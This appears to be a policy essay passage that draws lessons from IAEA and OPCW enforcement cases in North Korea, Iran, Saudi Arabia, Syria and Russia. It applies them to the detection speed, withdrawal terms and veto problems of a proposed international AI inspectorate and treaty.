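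When inspectors find a discrepancy, the IAEA first asks the state to explain it. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the Director General takes the matter to the 35-country Board of Governors, which can demand that the state cooperate. If the Board finds the state in non-compliance, the agency's Statute requires it to report the finding to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.

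The Board can also cut off technical help, and the General Conference, where all members vote, can suspend a state's membership rights if the Board recommends it. These are mild penalties for a government that wants a bomb. Wasil (2024) points out in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that the agency does not itself punish violators, so enforcement depends on the Security Council and individual countries. The Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members, which are also the NPT's nuclear-weapon states, can veto either.

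### North Korea, 1992–94

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. The next month, North Korea declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors took samples at the reprocessing plant. Because plutonium-241 decays into americium at a known rate, laboratories could estimate when North Korea had separated the plutonium. The results pointed to several operations, but the inspectors could not tell whether North Korea was hiding grams or kilograms.

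American satellite images showed two sites that seemed to hold waste from the undeclared work. In February 1993, the IAEA asked for a special inspection of both. North Korea said they were military sites and refused. On 12 March it announced that it was leaving the NPT, which allows a member to withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council on 1 April. In May the Council called on North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect.

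In spring 1994, North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor without letting inspectors set aside the ones that could have revealed the reactor's history. It left the IAEA in June, while the United States considered bombing the site. Former US president Jimmy Carter then visited Pyongyang, and in October the United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea froze its reactor and reprocessing plant under IAEA monitoring in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The deal put off inspection of the waste sites.

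The freeze lasted eight years. At the end of 2002 North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it left the treaty, arguing that only one day of its 1993 withdrawal notice remained. It tested a bomb in 2006. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, but this has not made North Korea give up any of its weapons.

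Inspectors exposed North Korea's false declaration within months of their first visit, fourteen years before the country's first nuclear test. Diplomats used that time to negotiate a long freeze on plutonium production, but they never learned how much plutonium North Korea had hidden.

### Iran, 2002–18

In August 2002, an exiled Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped its weapons work in autumn 2003, mainly because of international pressure after its secret activities were exposed. If they were right, exposure changed Iran's behaviour before the UN imposed sanctions. Exposure did not stop enrichment, which Iran said was for peaceful purposes.

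The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006. The Council ordered Iran to stop certain nuclear activities and imposed a series of sanctions when it did not (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). The first sanctions came in December 2006, more than four years after the disclosures.

Sanctions helped bring about the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on enrichment and extensive inspections in exchange for relief. The negotiators wanted to lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough material for one bomb, to about a year. Inspectors could then raise the alarm while other governments still had months to act.

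The United States left the deal in 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Wasil recounts that the first Trump administration thought Iran had conceded too little and the inspections were too weak. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019 and started enriching uranium to 60 per cent in 2021, close to the 90 per cent typically used in weapons. Verification had worked, but it could not keep the United States in an agreement that its new government disliked.

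### Iran after the strikes of June 2025

By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). That uranium contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or a little over ten significant quantities. IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi warned that it could be enough for up to ten bombs.

On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance for not cooperating with an investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel started bombing that day (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The United States joined the attack, and the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating.

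Iran suspended cooperation later that month. It complained that the agency had failed to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). In November 2025 the IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites, but Iran kept them out of the bombed ones.

UN sanctions had returned that September through "snapback", a mechanism in the Council resolution that endorsed the 2015 deal. If a party to the deal complained that Iran was breaking it, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Iran's allies could not block the sanctions. Even with the sanctions back in force, Iran did not admit inspectors to the bombed sites.

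The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, and more nuclear sites came under attack. In June, the American and Iranian presidents signed an interim agreement that gave the two sides 60 days to reach a final deal. Iran would, at a minimum, dilute its enriched uranium on site under IAEA supervision, using a procedure still to be negotiated (Krauss, *What remains of the Iran deal as fighting rages*, 2026). Grossi said of the inspections, "This is going to happen" (ABC News, *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's nuclear sites*, 2026). The day before, an Iranian spokesman had said that no visits to the bombed sites were planned.

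The agreement collapsed within a month, after Iran attacked ships in the Strait of Hormuz and the United States resumed air strikes. President Trump declared the agreement over on 8 July, and the deadline for a final deal passed on 17 August, according to Xinhua's *Why U.S. finds itself in stalemate as 60-day peace deadline expires* (2026).

On 9 September 2026, the Board voted 23–3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) called this a step the Statute requires. The Board had waited 15 months after its finding to take it. Russia and China voted against, and the Arms Control Association considers Council action unlikely because both have vetoes. Iran's ambassador said the strikes had made safe access "materially impossible", but the United States, Britain, France and Germany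 replied that no technical reason prevented inspections. Iran's president offered to accept verification as part of a wider diplomatic deal.

Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that, by mid-November, inspectors had visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the latest quarter. The agency did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Nobody outside Iran could verify what had happened to the uranium enriched to 60 per cent. The agency aims to detect the loss of such uranium within a month, but it had been unable to check the stock for 17 months.

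The bombing probably set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, and in June 2026 both Iran and the IAEA said enrichment had stopped. But it also ended the detailed monitoring that would have warned of a rapid attempt to build a bomb. Other governments may now be warier of telling inspectors where their most important facilities are. A state that declared its largest data centres to an AI inspectorate would have the same worry.

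### A Saudi agreement without the Additional Protocol

In July 2026, the United States and Saudi Arabia signed a civil nuclear cooperation agreement that does not require Saudi Arabia to adopt the Additional Protocol. Saudi Arabia recently accepted a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and a separate bilateral arrangement would add inspections only at sites where it cooperates with the United States. A two-year joint study will consider whether Saudi Arabia should have its own enrichment plant, according to AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026).

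In a November 2026 brief urging the Senate to reject the agreement, the Arms Control Association says inspectors would have no assured access to undeclared sites and no access to uranium mines or to workshops that develop centrifuges without using uranium. They could not take environmental samples over wide areas. The association also objects that the agreement could lead to uranium enrichment in a country that has threatened to build nuclear weapons if Iran does. It notes that in 2020 Trump himself urged all countries to adopt the protocol.

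Grossi, however, called the inspection terms "very satisfactory", as Murphy (2026) reports in *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections*. The terms go further than a comprehensive safeguards agreement alone, but they leave out the tools for finding a secret programme early. Inspectors might first learn of one from a foreign intelligence agency or a defector, as happened with Natanz.

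On 1 December, Senate opponents of the Saudi nuclear agreement expected a vote within days on blocking it (Zengerle, 2026, *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*). AGSI expected the agreement to come into force that month. A country that exports AI chips could likewise accept weaker inspections to win a large customer or an ally.

### Chemical weapons in Syria and Russia

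Wasil finds that the OPCW, the chemical weapons inspectorate, depends on powerful states in the same way. In 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, the United States threatened air strikes, then agreed with Russia on a plan to disarm Syria. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. When investigators later found that it had continued to use chemical weapons, OPCW members suspended some of its rights in 2021, but Russia blocked tougher measures in the Security Council.

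In 2024, the United States concluded that Russian forces had used chemical weapons against Ukrainian troops. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council and faced American sanctions. But Wasil found that, as of November 2024, the OPCW had not opened an official investigation into the alleged violations. Syria had needed Russia's protection to avoid harsher penalties, whereas Russia can use its own veto in the UN Security Council. The United States and China also have vetoes there, so they would be in Russia's position under an AI treaty.

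Wasil still thinks such agreements are worth having. He expects compliance to rise and fall, and argues that an AI agreement needs to last only long enough for researchers to learn how to build advanced systems safely. The nuclear record gives this some support. North Korea's freeze lasted eight years and Iran kept to the main limits of its deal for about three and a half, either of which would be a long time in AI research.

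### How much warning AI would give

Miles Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, concludes from the fighting in Iran that an AI inspectorate could not resolve international crises by itself. He still favours creating an international one, and expects chip supply chains to be easier to monitor than nuclear ones. The inspectorate would need access to the largest data centres and a reputation for neutrality. He thinks the IAEA largely has the equivalent access and reputation, and that hardly anyone doubted its main findings about Iran, yet "bombs are still falling". Iran's anger at the agency for not condemning the attacks also suggests that an inspectorate can lose a state's trust even when its findings are correct.

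Brundage also describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could measure Iran's enriched uranium, but the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. For AI, he expects the ten largest data centres to be fairly easy to track and the top thousand to be much harder. Inspectors might miss a company switching off a safety feature that was slowing its research. He thinks an AI breakout could take months, but might take only hours, minutes or seconds.

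The next table compares how quickly violations can happen with how quickly governments have responded. The AI figures use the examples from earlier sections.

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| Copying a one-terabyte model over a fast link | 13 minutes |
| Reaching 10<sup>24</sup> operations on 10,000 chips at full speed | 28 hours |
| Turning highly enriched uranium compounds into bomb parts | 1–3 weeks |
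| Reaching 10<sup>24</sup> operations on 320 hidden chips | 90 days |
| From North Korea's refusal to the first Council resolution, 1993 | 3 months |
| Iran's breakout time under the 2015 deal | About a year |
| From the finding against Iran to its referral, 2025–26 | 15 months |
| From the Natanz disclosures to the first UN sanctions, 2002–06 | 52 months |

If the dangerous step is finishing a training run, the best warning comes before the run starts, while a developer is buying chips and building a data centre. According to Finke, the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months. But a country that already has large data centres for permitted work can skip this stage. Inspectors would then have to detect the run while it was under way. Even if they detected a 90-day run after 30 days, only 60 days would remain, which is less time than the Security Council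 took to pass its first resolution on North Korea.

If the dangerous step is copying a file, inspectors may get no warning. Late detection is also less useful than it is for nuclear material. Inspectors can watch a state dilute its uranium, as provided for in the interim deal with Iran, and measure the result. But if they watched a government delete a model, they could not confirm that it had kept no copy.

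Brundage hopes trustworthy AI auditors could help inspectors keep up. These auditors might shorten the time it takes to find a violation, but governments would still have to decide how to respond.

### Leaving an agreement

A state can also avoid inspections by leaving the treaty. Finke examines how an AI agreement between the NATO countries and China might end, assuming that it limits training compute and that members cannot switch off each other's chips. He argues that states would then comply mainly to protect their reputations. The American exit from the Iran deal suggests that a great power may be willing to accept damage to its reputation.

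None of the treaties Finke surveys sets specific conditions for ending the whole agreement, but most explain how a dissatisfied member may leave. He recommends a fixed initial period, after which a new organisation would specify when AI development could safely resume. Members could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. Leaving out a withdrawal clause would make exit harder to justify legally, but it might deter states from joining or lead members to break the treaty rather than withdraw.

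Finke suggests four months' notice of withdrawal. He reasons that a country outside the agreement might suddenly obtain enough chips to catch up, and members would need to be free to respond before it finished its data centre. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 international agreements.

That notice period works better against a danger from outside the agreement than from a member. A leading AI power that withdrew would already have its data centres, so it could begin a forbidden run the day its notice expired. The others would have four months to prepare, if it obeyed the rules until then. North Korea gave notice only after inspectors had caught it in a false declaration, and ten years later it claimed that it owed just one more day of notice.

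### Inspected states with vetoes

Iran's complaints show how the NPT's division between the nuclear-weapon states and everyone else can damage cooperation. Iran objects that the Board's resolution demanded its compliance while ignoring the attacks on its nuclear sites. The United States, which took part in those attacks, co-sponsored the resolution.

An AI treaty that copied this division would be easier to enforce against small countries but would exempt the most advanced developers. A treaty that bound the United States and China equally would be fairer and would cover the main danger, but either country could veto any UN action against itself. The American government currently opposes global AI regulation, so it is unlikely even to join such a treaty.

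The two countries could enforce a treaty without a Council vote by each threatening to resume its own AI work if the other cheated. This threat could deter a government that believed its rival would detect cheating in time and restart quickly. But carrying it out would end the agreement. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty, and in 2019 it withdrew. Withdrawing freed the United States to build the banned missiles but did not make Russia give up its own.

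Another model is snapback, in which penalties take effect unless governments vote to stop them. Members of an AI treaty could agree in advance to halt chip exports to any state that refused an inspection. That would hurt a country that depended on imports, but do little to the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

The fastest response would be possible if chips required cryptographic permission from several governments for each large training run. Finke calls this the more favourable scenario, because a member could stop a rival's run by withholding its key. This would take effect within the hours that matter, without a Council vote. But it would also let either power halt the other's permitted work during an unrelated dispute, and engineers have not yet built chips that both would trust.
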